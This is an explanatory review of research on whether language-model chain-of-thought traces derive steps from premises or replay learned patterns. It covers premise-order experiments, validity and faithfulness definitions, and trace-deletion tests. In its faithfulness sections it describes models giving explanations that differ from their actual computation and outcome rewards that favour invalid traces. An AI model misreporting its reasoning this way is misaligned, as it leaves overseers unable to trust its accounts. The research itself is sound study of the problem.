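# Does chain-of-thought reasoning in language models follow the premises or replay learned step patterns?

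## What would count as following the premises

Chain of thought is the practice of having a language model write intermediate steps, which researchers call a trace, before its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, described it as a way of prompting. They put a few worked examples before a question, and sufficiently large models then wrote out their own solutions step by step. With eight such examples, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, achieved the best score at the time on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Reasoning models, which came later, need no examples because their developers train them, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long traces before answering.

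A chain-of-thought trace reads like an argument, and many people treat it as one. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on the subject and estimated that 21.7% base a method or a safety claim on treating the trace as an account of the model's internal computation. A more basic doubt is whether the model works out each step from the premises, meaning the facts and rules stated in the problem. It may instead have met so many similar problems in training that it writes the steps that usually go with them, whether or not the premises support those steps.

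Suppose a model is given the fact A and the rules "if A then B", "if B then C" and "if C then D", and is asked whether D holds. The expected trace is "A, so B, so C, so D". A current model will write this easily, but we can't tell from the text alone whether it followed the premises or replayed a learned pattern of steps.

### How a model writes a trace

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, describes the model as one fixed function κ, which turns a context x into a probability distribution κ(· | x) over next tokens. The software around the model picks a token, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. This loop produces both the reasoning steps and the answer. For example, a model that has just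 written "A holds, and if A then B, so" will very probably continue with "B". The model then takes B as input in the same way as the premises, and it would do the same with a mistaken step.

Writing steps down increases what a model can compute. A transformer, the network design behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each token. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives the intuition that, without written steps, a model can perform no more operations in sequence than the depth of its network allows, while T written steps raise that limit to T. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) mention that standard transformers cannot decide whether two points in a graph are connected if they must answer at once. The question about D has this form, with letters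 as the points and rules as the arrows between them. Three arrows are few enough for a single pass through the network, but a chain of several thousand may need the written steps.

Some evidence also suggests that models use the trace to store intermediate values. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) found that in two synthetic tasks with a small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, written tokens hold values that later steps use, like variables in a program. But a model can also fill the trace with a memorized sequence, and which it tends to do depends on its training.

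### How training shapes the steps

Most developers keep their training data private, but Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document every stage of training for the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 model family. The first stage, pretraining, covers up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text from the web, academic papers and other sources. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. A further 100 billion tokens lean towards mathematics, code and question answering, and already include some traces. The next-token objective makes no reference to logic. In Højer's view, whatever logic a model applies is the logic of the data, reproduced as a statistical regularity.

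The next stage is fine-tuning on worked solutions. Olmo 3 was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million examples, with traces written by other models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. About 753,000 of these are mathematics examples from a collection that repeats each problem sixteen times with different completions. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the tokens now belong to a solution. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) points out that this objective does not distinguish examples that teach inference from examples on which the model lowers its error by matching templates or memorising answers. The filters that Ettinger and colleagues list would not help much here, because they remove incomplete traces, heavy repetition and code that fails its tests, but do not check mathematical traces step by step.

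In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, and training makes the successful ones more probable. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, applied it directly to a pretrained model, without fine-tuning on solutions first. They rewarded correct final answers and proper formatting but did not constrain the reasoning, so a habitual sequence of steps that ended on the right number could receive the same reward as a proof. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, observe that this kind of reward favours traces that help produce correct answers without enforcing that they are valid derivations.

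Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can produce solutions that earlier training had not already made likely. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained small models on synthetic arithmetic problems of two to ten operations and counted a solution as right only if its steps matched the structure of the problem. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning raised success at the first attempt but not the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts, so it seems only to have made existing solutions more frequent. When the training problems were slightly too hard, at 11 to 14 operations, that share did rise, including on problems of 15 to 20 operations. Rewarding correct intermediate steps as well improved the accuracy and the reasoning. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in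 *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found a similar split in chess. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it made correct moves more common where they had been almost absent, though it also reinforced wrong moves. At least in such closed domains, a model can go beyond the sequences it imitated.

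### Derivation and the dependency graph

A derivation is a sequence of steps in which each follows from the premises or from earlier steps. To make this checkable, researchers draw a dependency graph, which shows the premises and earlier steps that each step needs. In the example, B needs A and the rule "if A then B"; C needs B and the rule "if B then C"; D needs C and the rule "if C then D". *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) defines the graph of a solution as G = (V, E), where V is the set of steps and E contains an arrow from one step to another whenever the second uses the result of the first.

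No premise in the example depends on another, so the four premises can appear in any of 24 orders. For example, "If C then D; if A then B; A; if B then C" is the same problem. The steps B, C and D can be arranged in six orders, but only the order B, C, D puts every step after the steps it needs. Such an order is called a topological order, and many graphs have several. If the problem also contained the rule "if A then E", step E could come before, between or after the other three, which would give four valid orders. Indirect dependencies also count, so D must come after B even though it doesn't use B directly.

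Premises are in forward order when they appear in the order a derivation uses them. Changing the order doesn't change what follows from the premises, but many models do worse when the premises aren't in forward order.

A trace is valid if every step uses the right inputs and is computed correctly. Puduppully and colleagues use a program to check this for synthetic word problems. It verifies that every quantity in a step was defined earlier, that the step uses exactly the inputs in the dependency graph, that the arithmetic is right, and that the trace ends with the requested quantity. Using the wrong input counts as an error even if it has the same value as the right one. By the same standard, "A, so C, so B, so D" is invalid, even though all four statements hold and the conclusion is correct.

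### Four ways to a correct trace

A model could produce a valid trace such as "A, so B, so C, so D" in at least four ways.

A model that solves a problem may have recalled a stored solution. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines memorisation as the near-exact reproduction of a token sequence seen before, which typically survives only small changes in wording. Developers guard against this by deleting training examples that overlap with test problems. For Olmo 3, they deleted a training example if it contained at least half of a test problem's eight-token sequences. This filter catches copies but misses training examples that share a test problem's method of solution and little of its wording.

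A recipe is a fixed sequence or template of steps, learned from training data and applied because the problem looks familiar. Replay means producing those steps whether or not the premises support them. One recipe for letter problems would be to write the letters in alphabetical order up to the one in the question. Another would be to write each rule's conclusion in the order the rules are listed. Both give a perfect trace when the premises are in forward order.

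Shortcuts are rules that give right answers on the training problems without the intended derivation. If D follows from the premises in every training problem where it appears after "then", a model can learn to answer yes whenever it sees that pattern. The steps it writes are then unnecessary for reaching the answer.

The remaining possibility is derivation, in which the model searches for a rule whose condition is already established, writes the conclusion, and repeats until it reaches D or no rule applies. Nwadike and colleagues describe reasoning in general as a search of this type. It produces a series of states s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁) and so on, and stops at the first state that satisfies a stopping condition H(x, s). In their definition, both the next operation and the stopping point depend on the intermediate states. In the example, a state is the set of letters established so far,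 which grows from {A} to {A, B}, {A, B, C} and {A, B, C, D}.

These accounts overlap, because the search procedure is also a template that a model learns from training data. The recipe of going down the list and writing each conclusion becomes a correct general method for every problem of this kind if the model also skips each rule until its condition is established and goes through the list again until nothing new turns up. Whether a model is deriving its conclusions therefore depends on whether the premises at hand determine its steps, not on whether it learned the procedure.

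A model's familiarity with a type of problem also doesn't show whether it is following the premises or replaying learned steps. Nwadike and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen three grade-school problems may have to reason about the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 may solve the next by something like muscle memory. That is a real risk, but a model might also need 10,000 varied problems to learn the general method. Højer would not call even the general method reasoning, because it is still a regularity learned from data. His objection has force insofar as the training objective doesn't guarantee that the method will hold on the next problem, but researchers can test whether it does.

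### Testing from two sides

If a model derives its answer from the premises, it should give the same answer when the problem is changed without altering its meaning, and a different answer when the change affects what follows from the premises. The table applies one change of each type to the example.

| How the model arrives at its answer | Rules in reverse order (D still follows) | "If B then C" becomes "if B then E" (D no longer follows) |
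|---|---|---|
| Recall of a stored solution | "Yes", if the text is still similar enough to trigger it | "Yes" |
| Recipe: letters in alphabetical order | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Recipe: conclusion of each rule, as listed | "Yes", with the steps in the order D, C, B | "Yes", with an unsupported step to D |
| Shortcut: D stands after a "then" | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Derivation | "Yes" | "D does not follow" |

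Every method in the table can pass the first test, some because they ignore the premises altogether, so insensitivity to order doesn't show on its own that a model follows the premises. Sensitivity to order doesn't show the opposite, since a model that does derive its steps may still lose its place in a scrambled list. The second test separates the methods in this case, but it must be repeated with different alterations, because a model that answers "does not follow" whenever it sees an unusual letter would pass a single trial. Shuffling the sentences of a finished trace tests how a model reads a trace, not how it writes one.

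Højer states the two requirements formally. Let t be a change that preserves logic. A model is approximately invariant under t if its output distributions κ(· | x) and κ(· | t(x)) differ by at most a small ε in total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes). A model that printed "yes" after every prompt would meet this requirement with ε = 0. The second requirement is that whenever a rule of inference r leads from x to y, the model should give y a probability of at least 1 − δ. The model that always prints "yes" fails this requirement because different premises lead to different conclusions.

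Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested changes to both premises and wording in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*. They used grade-school problems that versions of DeepSeek-R1 had answered correctly at least once in ten attempts without writing a reasoning trace, which raises the suspicion that the models recalled the answers. They then either changed one number, so that the old answer should no longer be right, or paraphrased and reordered the text. In English, the 32-billion-parameter model gave the old answer to 32% of the problems with a changed number when it wrote no trace, and to 20% when it wrote one. Its accuracy on the paraphrased problems was 81% without a trace and 99% with one.

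Liu and colleagues conclude that the models memorise in part but mostly recompute. The figures give some support to this, and they probably overstate recall somewhat, because about a tenth of the edited problems had the same answer as before. The weak point is that the measure for changed numbers records only whether the old answer disappears, so a model that was merely confused by the edit would also do well on it. A full test has to check whether the model gives the new correct answer.

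### Correct, valid, faithful

Any trace raises three separate questions: whether the answer is right, whether the trace is valid, and whether the trace describes the computation that produced the answer. The last property is called faithfulness. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked in 2025 whether a model's written explanation gives the actual steps it took or whether the model is sometimes "fabricating a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion".

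A model can reach a correct answer through an invalid trace. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without noting the change, and gets the perimeter right. Faithfulness is harder to judge because it concerns what happened inside the network. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, part of its computation works like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When it was asked how it got the result, its explanation described the schoolbook method of carrying digits. That method is a valid way to add, but the explanation leaves out part of what the model did. Because the model produced the explanation after the answer, the example shows that an explanation can differ from the computation, but not how often this happens in a chain of thought written before the answer.

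Barez and colleagues list four conditions for a faithful trace. Its steps must be causally relevant, so that replacing a step C with "not C" would change the answer. The conclusion must depend on the steps rather than on something else, such as a hint elsewhere in the prompt. The trace must be complete, which means it discloses every critical cause, though not every internal operation. Finally, it must be sound by the standards of good reasoning. This last condition fits poorly with the others, and Barez and colleagues say it is not a strict requirement, since a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. Puduppully and colleagues avoid this problem by treating validity and faithfulness separately, as do Nwadike and colleagues.

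*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives a more compact definition, in which the prompt P should influence the answer A only through the chain of thought C (P → C → A). With an unfaithful trace, the prompt can also influence the answer directly (P → A). If the trace contains everything in the prompt that bears on the answer, knowing the prompt as well adds no information about the answer.

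A trace can be faithful by that definition without being derived from the premises. A model that writes B, C and D because it has learned that pattern, and then reads its answer off the last line, has used the trace to reach the answer even if it never used the rules. A model may also derive D from the premises within a single pass and then write a conventional trace that played no part in the result. Evidence that a trace is unfaithful is therefore not by itself evidence of replay.

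## Reordering the premises of a problem

Suppose the rules of the letter problem appear in the order R3 ("if C then D"), R1 ("if A then B"), R2 ("if B then C"). A model that derives its steps from the premises must skip R3 at first and return to it after establishing C.

In experiments from 2024, language models were much less accurate when a problem's premises were reordered. Newer models do much better when they write out their reasoning, but the main evidence for this comes from a task that has a shortcut.

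### Rule problems in five orders

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, generated logic problems with made-up words. The model had to prove a conclusion, such as "Alice is wozz", from a list of facts and rules like "if fum, then wozz". Some rules had two or three conditions that must all hold. Each proof needed between 4 and 12 rules, and the researchers added 0, 5 or 10 distractors, which are rules the proof didn't need. The conclusion was true in every problem, so they couldn't judge the model's reasoning from a "yes" alone. They counted an answer as correct only if every step of the proof was valid and the model hadn't invented any facts or rules.

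To measure how far a list departs from forward order, they used Kendall's tau, which compares two orderings pair by pair. Let S be the number of pairs of rules in the same relative order as in the forward list, and O the number in the opposite order. Then

τ = (S − O) / (S + O)

The order R3, R1, R2 contains three pairs. R1 still comes before R2, but R3 now comes before both, so S = 1, O = 2 and τ = (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3. τ is 1 for the forward order and −1 for its exact reverse. Twelve rules make 66 pairs, of which about a quarter are out of order at τ = 0.5 and half at τ = 0.

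Chen and colleagues tested four models on 200 problems for each number of rules. The table gives the percentage of valid proofs for problems with 12 rules and no distractors.

| Model | Forward (τ = 1) | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0 | τ = −0.5 | Reverse (τ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5 | 76.0 | 82.0 | 84.5 | 84.0 |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0 | 74.5 | 65.5 | 59.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
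| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All four models did best in forward order. The effect grew with the length of the proof. With only four rules, GPT-4-turbo scored about 99% in any order. Distractors made the problems harder. With 12 rules and 10 distractors, GPT-4-turbo scored 57.5% in forward order and 33.0% at τ = 0.5.

Language models sometimes overlook information in the middle of a long text, so Chen and colleagues tested whether that could explain the effect of reordering. They placed the relevant rules at the beginning, middle or end of the list, among 10 distractors. With 12 rules, their position changed PaLM 2-L's accuracy by at most 3.5 points, while changing the order of the relevant rules roughly halved it.

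### Taking the rules as they come

In the failed proofs, models either declared that the conclusion could not be proved, invented a rule, or invented a fact. Invented facts were usually the most common error, and they became more frequent as the premises moved further from forward order. PaLM 2-L invented a fact in 8.5% of its attempts in forward order and 30.0% in reverse order. For GPT-4-turbo, the figures were 1.5% and 12.5%.

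Chen and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to use the rules in the order listed. Given R3, R1, R2, a model with this tendency applies R3 first. R3 requires C, which hasn't been established yet, so the model writes that C holds and concludes D.

Writing each rule's conclusion in the order listed would produce this type of invented fact, so such a fact is good evidence of replay. But this pattern can't explain most of GPT-4-turbo's results. A model that only followed it would fail on nearly every shuffled problem with 12 rules, and GPT-4-turbo wrote a completely valid proof for at least 76% of them in each order. It must usually have searched for a rule that applied. Some of its failures also look like unsuccessful searches, since at τ = 0.5 it wrongly answered that the conclusion was unprovable in 10.5% of its attempts. GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro fit the pattern better, because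 they proved almost nothing outside forward order, though they were weak in forward order too.

With 10 or 11 rules, GPT-4-turbo did somewhat better on reversed lists than on shuffled ones, which also suggests that it had more than one method. A reversed list suits backward chaining, in which the solver starts from the goal D, finds the rule that concludes D from C, then looks for a rule that concludes C, and so on back to the facts.

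### Reordered word problems

Chen and colleagues also built R-GSM, a set of reordered word problems based on the grade-school problems in GSM8K. They took problems of at least five sentences, kept the final question in place, rearranged the other sentences and edited some words to keep the grammar correct. This gave 220 pairs, each containing an original problem and its reordered version.

Accuracy fell from 94.1% on the original problems to 85.0% on the reordered versions for GPT-4-turbo, from 86.4% to 79.5% for PaLM 2-L, from 80.5% to 69.1% for Gemini 1.0 Pro, and from 67.3% to 51.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo. The errors resembled those in the rule problems. In one example, the number of gerbils depends on the number of fish, which the reordered text gives only later. GPT-3.5-turbo instead used the number of rabbits, which it had just calculated.

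The size of these drops is hard to interpret because of how the researchers chose the orderings. For each problem, a program tried orderings until a model gave a wrong answer, and the researchers could then use that ordering if it didn't change the problem's correct answer. A set built this way will show a drop even if most reorderings do no harm. The rule problems don't have this flaw because the researchers chose their orderings by tau, not by whether a model failed.

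Reordering may also have changed the meaning of some stories. In one, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in 20-dollar bills, uses half of the remaining bills after getting home, triples his money and changes it all into 5-dollar bills. The fact that he lost 10 bills while getting home comes only after these events. If he lost them on the way from the bank, he ends up with 240 bills. All four models failed on this version. The wrong answer that Chen and colleagues print, 290, comes from subtracting the 10 bills at the end. Readers normally take the events of a story in the order told, so this mistake is understandable. Errors about the order of events made up 45% of GPT-4-turbo's failures on problems it had solved in their original form.

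### Newer models and a longer list

Newer models have since replaced all four of these. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested several of the newer models on a simpler kind of problem. The prompt describes people standing in a line, with one sentence for each pair of neighbours, such as "Heather is in front of Charles". The sentences come in random order, and the task is to determine whether the person at one end stands in front of the person at the other. The line has between 4 and 1,024 people, so the longest prompts contain 1,023 premises. Each problem also has an equivalent version, which reshuffles the sentences and rewords some of them with the converse phrase ("Charles is behind Heather").

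Jiang and Zhai call their approach competence-based evaluation, after Noam Chomsky's distinction between knowing a language and using it. To count as competent, a model must answer correctly at every size and in every equivalent version.

In the main tests, the models answered yes or no without written reasoning. Jiang and Zhai measured the effect of each change separately for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Reshuffling alone changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Turning every sentence around while keeping the order lowered accuracy far more, from 93.1% to 84.1% for GPT-4.1 and from 94.1% to 82.4% for GPT-5.

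This result doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues. Jiang and Zhai's original prompts were already in random order, so they compared one random order with another and didn't test the forward order that had helped the older models. Their result shows only that one random order is about as hard as another. Some individual answers still changed: GPT-4.1 gave the same answer 96.4% of the time when they resent an identical prompt, and 92.6% of the time when they reshuffled the premises.

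A test with invented words shows more clearly whether models use what a problem states. Jiang and Zhai replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "vorpward" and "morpward", and explained in the prompt that each was the converse of the other. Without written reasoning, the models could not apply this rule. For every model they tested on these words, the answers to the two versions agreed hardly more often than chance.

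### Counting pairs of answers

Average accuracy can hide answers that change from one version to the next, so Jiang and Zhai score each pair of versions together. They write R for the share of pairs with both answers correct, D for the share with both wrong, and U for the share with exactly one correct. It follows that

R + D + U = 1, and mean accuracy = R + U/2

Robust correctness (R) is the share of pairs in which a model gets both versions right. With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1 had a mean accuracy of 73.1% but a robust correctness of only 56.8%, because it got only one version right in 32.7% of the pairs.

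Agreement between versions (R + D) isn't enough either. A model that always answers "yes" would have perfect agreement, just as it would pass Højer's invariance requirement, but its robust correctness would be only 50% because half the correct answers are "no".

### A shortcut through the line

A model can solve these problems without following the whole chain. The question is always about the two people at the ends of the line, and each of them has only one neighbour, so each appears in only one sentence. If Heather is at an end and her sentence is "Heather is in front of Charles", she must be at the front, and the model doesn't need the other premises. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge this shortcut and don't treat success on a long line as evidence of a long derivation.

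The shortcut might also explain why converse phrasing did more harm than reshuffling. A model that looks up one sentence can find it anywhere in the list. But if it judges by whether the name comes first in that sentence, it will make a mistake when the sentence is worded as "Charles is behind Heather". The results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

An earlier version of the test accidentally contained another shortcut. Each prompt also lists the people's names, and the program had printed them in the order the people stood. After training on such prompts, a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored at least 99% even with 2,048 people. Once Jiang and Zhai shuffled the names, it scored between 62% and 66%. The larger Qwen3.5-27B, which had no such training, also did worse with shuffled names, scoring 77.3% compared with 90.5% when the names were in order.

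Jiang and Zhai also tried a task closer to the rule problems, in which models had to say whether a goal followed from a set of if-then rules. When it didn't, the prompt still contained a rule with the goal after "then", but the chain leading to the goal had a gap, so models couldn't find the answer just by checking for such a rule. With 32 rules, all eight models were within four points of chance on the original versions. But they again had to answer immediately, and a long chain may need written steps.

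### What written reasoning changes

Jiang and Zhai gave the line problems to GPT-5.4, an OpenAI reasoning model, at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that affects how much the model writes before it answers. On problems with up to 1,024 people, it correctly answered 77.1% of the original versions and 82.6% of the equivalent ones without written reasoning, and 99.9% and 99.4% at high effort. It used an average of 2,052 reasoning tokens on the originals and 3,455 on the equivalent versions. Qwen3.5-27B was also almost always right when it wrote out its reasoning and finished, but it often reached its limit of 24,000 tokens first, which lowered its overall accuracy to 87.0% on the originals and 79.1% on the equivalent versions.

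With 2,048 people, GPT-5.4 at high effort scored 94.0% on the original versions and 65.0% on the equivalent ones. These scores and the rate of agreement imply that it got both versions right in about 63% of the pairs. None of its answers broke off early, so it had not hit a length limit.

The 65% can't be attributed to length alone, because the program also wrote the equivalent versions differently at this size. Up to 1,024 people, the turned-round sentences all described one continuous stretch at the back of the line. At 2,048, the program turned each sentence round with probability one half, which scattered the two phrasings along the whole line. The original versions kept their phrasing, so their smaller loss probably comes from length.

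At low effort, GPT-5.4 seems to have stopped reasoning early on the equivalent versions with 2,048 people. It wrote 910 reasoning tokens on average, compared with 3,623 for the originals, and scored 53.0%. Its answers to the two versions still agreed in 82.5% of the pairs, so agreement can be misleading if correctness isn't also measured.

### Two ways of training on the task

Jiang and Zhai then trained Qwen3.5-9B on other relations, such as order of arrival, and kept "in front of" and "behind" out of the training data. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers raised its accuracy to 100% on the relations it had trained on. On the relation left out, accuracy on the original versions stayed near chance, going from 55.6% to 56.4%. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on that relation to 81.2% on the original versions and 75.1% on the equivalent versions.

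The fine-tuned model had apparently learned which answers go with particular words, while the reinforcement-learned model had learned something closer to the general rule. But the comparison is imperfect because reinforcement learning used 19 relations, one of the fine-tuning runs used six, and the training budgets differed. The improvement was also limited. With 256 or more people, the reinforcement-learned model's answers to the two versions agreed less often than expected by chance, given how often it said "yes" or "no" overall.

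Reinforcement learning may mostly have brought out an ability the model already had. Only 28 of the 600 training steps gave the model any signal to learn from, because in the others its attempts at each prompt were all correct or all wrong. Jiang and Zhai could also read the correct answer for short lines from the model's internal state before training, even though its outputs leaned heavily towards "yes". This fits what Zhang and colleagues found, that reinforcement learning on problems of familiar length makes existing solutions more frequent.

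### Orders that help and orders that don't matter

Shuffling can also improve results. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 2-SAT, a type of satisfiability problem. Each premise, or clause, states that at least one of two things is true, for example that Ann is on the blue team or Ben is on the red team. The model has to decide whether all the clauses can be true together and, if so, assign people to teams in a way that makes them true. Each clause is equivalent to two rules. If Ann isn't on the blue team, Ben must be on the red team, and if Ben isn't on the red team, Ann must be on the blue team.

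The researchers tested four open reasoning models on problems with the clauses either in the order their program had built them or in a random order. Order made a statistically significant difference in all four families of problems. In one family, where pairs of clauses force two variables to have the same value or opposite values, the models did better after shuffling.

Es-sebbani and colleagues suggest that adjacent clauses form misleading local patterns, which lead a model to settle on the wrong structure too soon. That would be a form of replay, since the order of the clauses would guide the steps. The explanation is uncertain, because they also report that the models identified these pairs correctly in the original order.

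In another family of problems, a single clause connects two otherwise separate groups of clauses. Moving this clause earlier or later in the list had no significant effect. Many of the models used the trace to restate the problem as an unordered set of constraints, which removed their dependence on the prompt's order, and then simplified it. Shuffling did make the results worse when the researchers doubled a problem by adding a copy of its clauses under new names.

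The construction order of a 2-SAT problem isn't a forward order in the sense used for the rule problems, because no single derivation uses the clauses from first to last. The results therefore show that reasoning models are still sensitive to order, but not that they do better when the premises follow the order of a proof.

### Order inside the network

In *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Tao (2026) studied 16 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and found that models that cope well with reordering represent different orders of the same problem quite differently. Each problem consisted of a list of function values, such as F(3) = 7, G(7) = −2, F(5) = 9 and G(9) = 4, and a question, such as the value of G(F(3)). Tao presented each of 100 problems in the same 50 orders.

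For each prompt, Tao recorded the model's internal state before it began to answer, in the form of a vector of numbers. Let μₚ be the average vector for order p across all problems, and μ the average over all orders. At each layer of the network, the measure is

SNR = (average squared distance of μₚ from μ) / (average squared distance of single problems from their μₚ)

leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero. A high value means that the internal state differs clearly from one order to another, relative to the variation between problems in the same order.

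Models with higher values tended to be more accurate. The rank correlation was 0.86 for two-step problems with four chains of distractors, 0.73 for two-step problems with seven chains, and 0.62 for three-step problems. The correlation for three-step problems was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for model size.

This is consistent with derivation, which requires only that the answer stay the same when the premises are reordered. Tracking where each premise is may help a model find the one it needs. But Tao points out that the measure may reflect only the position of the text, and that a correlation across models doesn't show that representing order helps them reason.

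### Premise order in people

People are sensitive to premise order too. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Dekeyser and colleagues (2000), who found that people prefer an order that lets them draw a conclusion after each premise. They also cite Girotto and colleagues (1997), who found no significant effect of order on the simple inference from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". But people made the harder inference from "if P then Q" and "not Q" to "not P" more easily when "not Q" came first.

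Chen and colleagues conclude that models are much more susceptible to premise order than people are. That may be true, but there is little evidence for it. In their study of people, Girotto and colleagues varied whether the fact or the rule came first, not the order of several rules, and Chen and colleagues report no results for people on their own problems. People might well lose track if they had to prove a conclusion from twelve shuffled rules without pen and paper.

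In some problems, the order of the premises affects people and models similarly. Suppose that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Suppose also that Sally has a king. It doesn't follow that Mary has an ace, since the second alternative could be true, but about 60% of people think it does. According to the erotetic theory of reasoning, people treat the two alternatives as possible answers to a question and discard the one that doesn't seem to match the new information.

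In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used this theory to generate 383 problems that should lead people into a fallacy, and gave them to 38 models. When they reversed the order of the premises, each model replaced between 20% and 88% of its fallacies with logically correct answers. The effect was statistically significant for 27 of the models. Richardson and colleagues don't infer from this that people and models reason by the same process. Models could also have learned the pattern from text written by people who make these mistakes.

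### Habit or reading direction

Chen and colleagues list several possible causes of the order effect, including the models' left-to-right design, the training objective and the mix of training data, but they do not test them against each other.

The model's design could produce the order effect without any learned habit. In models of this type, the internal state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. When the model reads R3 before R1 and R2, it can't yet connect R3 to anything. In forward order, it can work out B, C and D as it reads. Chen and colleagues cite studies of addition that support this explanation, in which small transformers trained from scratch learned to add long numbers better when the last digit came first. In that order, each digit of the sum depends only on the two digits at hand and the carry. These models had no earlier habits, so the advantage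 must have come from the way they process text.

But reading direction doesn't explain the differences between models. GPT-4-turbo and PaLM 2-L both read from left to right, yet PaLM 2-L did worst in reverse order, while GPT-4-turbo did at least as well there as in most shuffled orders. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models, all from 2024 or earlier, and found similar differences in problems with only two premises, such as "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird". In one type of inference, the GPT-4o models did better when the statement about the individual came first, while the GPT-4 Turbo models did worse. In another, the better order tended to switch when the prompt included worked examples. If reading direction were the only cause, the same order should have been best each time.

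The invented facts also suggest a learned habit. A model that only failed to find the next usable rule could stop or say that the proof was impossible, as GPT-4-turbo sometimes did. One would expect a model trained on proofs in which the next rule always applies to state an unproved fact so that the next rule on the list can be used. Reinforcement learning made Qwen3.5-9B more consistent across equivalent versions of a problem without changing the network's design, so training must account for at least part of a model's sensitivity to how a problem is presented.

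Both causes probably contribute. Reading direction makes forward order easier, and training text that mostly presents premises in the order they are used would also lead models to expect that order. To separate the two causes, researchers need to control premise order during training. They have done this by training small models on a single premise order and larger ones on shuffled premises.

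## Shuffling and deleting the steps of a finished trace

Researchers can alter the steps a model has already written rather than the premises of the problem. They have the model write a trace, shuffle, delete or mask parts of it, and put the altered version back into the model's context. The model must then answer the original question.

Suppose the frozen trace for the letter problem is "A holds, so B holds. B holds, so C holds. C holds, so D holds." Shuffling its sentences might give "C holds, so D holds. A holds, so B holds. B holds, so C holds." A model can still answer the question about D, because "D holds" is in the text. Reading the final answer off a finished trace in this way is called answer extraction.

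Models are very good at extracting the answer from a finished trace. On mathematics and multiple-choice questions, they lose little accuracy when the steps are in random order. But experiments on finished traces can't show whether the model followed the premises when it wrote them.

### Cutting a trace short

The first experiments of this type deleted steps instead of shuffling them. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each trace off after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer each time. If the model gave the same answer after one sentence as after all five, the other four probably did not influence it. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of science questions, it did so less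 than 10% of the time.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced traces with strings of dots, which didn't improve accuracy, and had a model reword the original traces, which made almost no difference. The benefit therefore came from the content of the steps, not from extra computation or the exact wording.

A simpler measure, used for models of different sizes, is how often a model gives the same answer with and without a trace. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated this test on other models and corrected for the models' tendency to favour certain answer letters. The corrected measure largely tracked accuracy (R² = 0.74). This is a problem for deletion tests in general, because a model that can solve a task without writing anything will seem to ignore its trace.

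The same problem affects a newer test on four reasoning models. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, took traces that had led to correct answers on GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and cut steps from the end. On average, they could remove 61% to 93% of the steps, depending on the model and the benchmark, before the model stopped giving the correct answer. In six of the eight model-benchmark pairs, the first step alone was enough for at least half of the traces. But the measure always keeps at least one step, so it can't show whether that step helped or the model could have answered without a trace.

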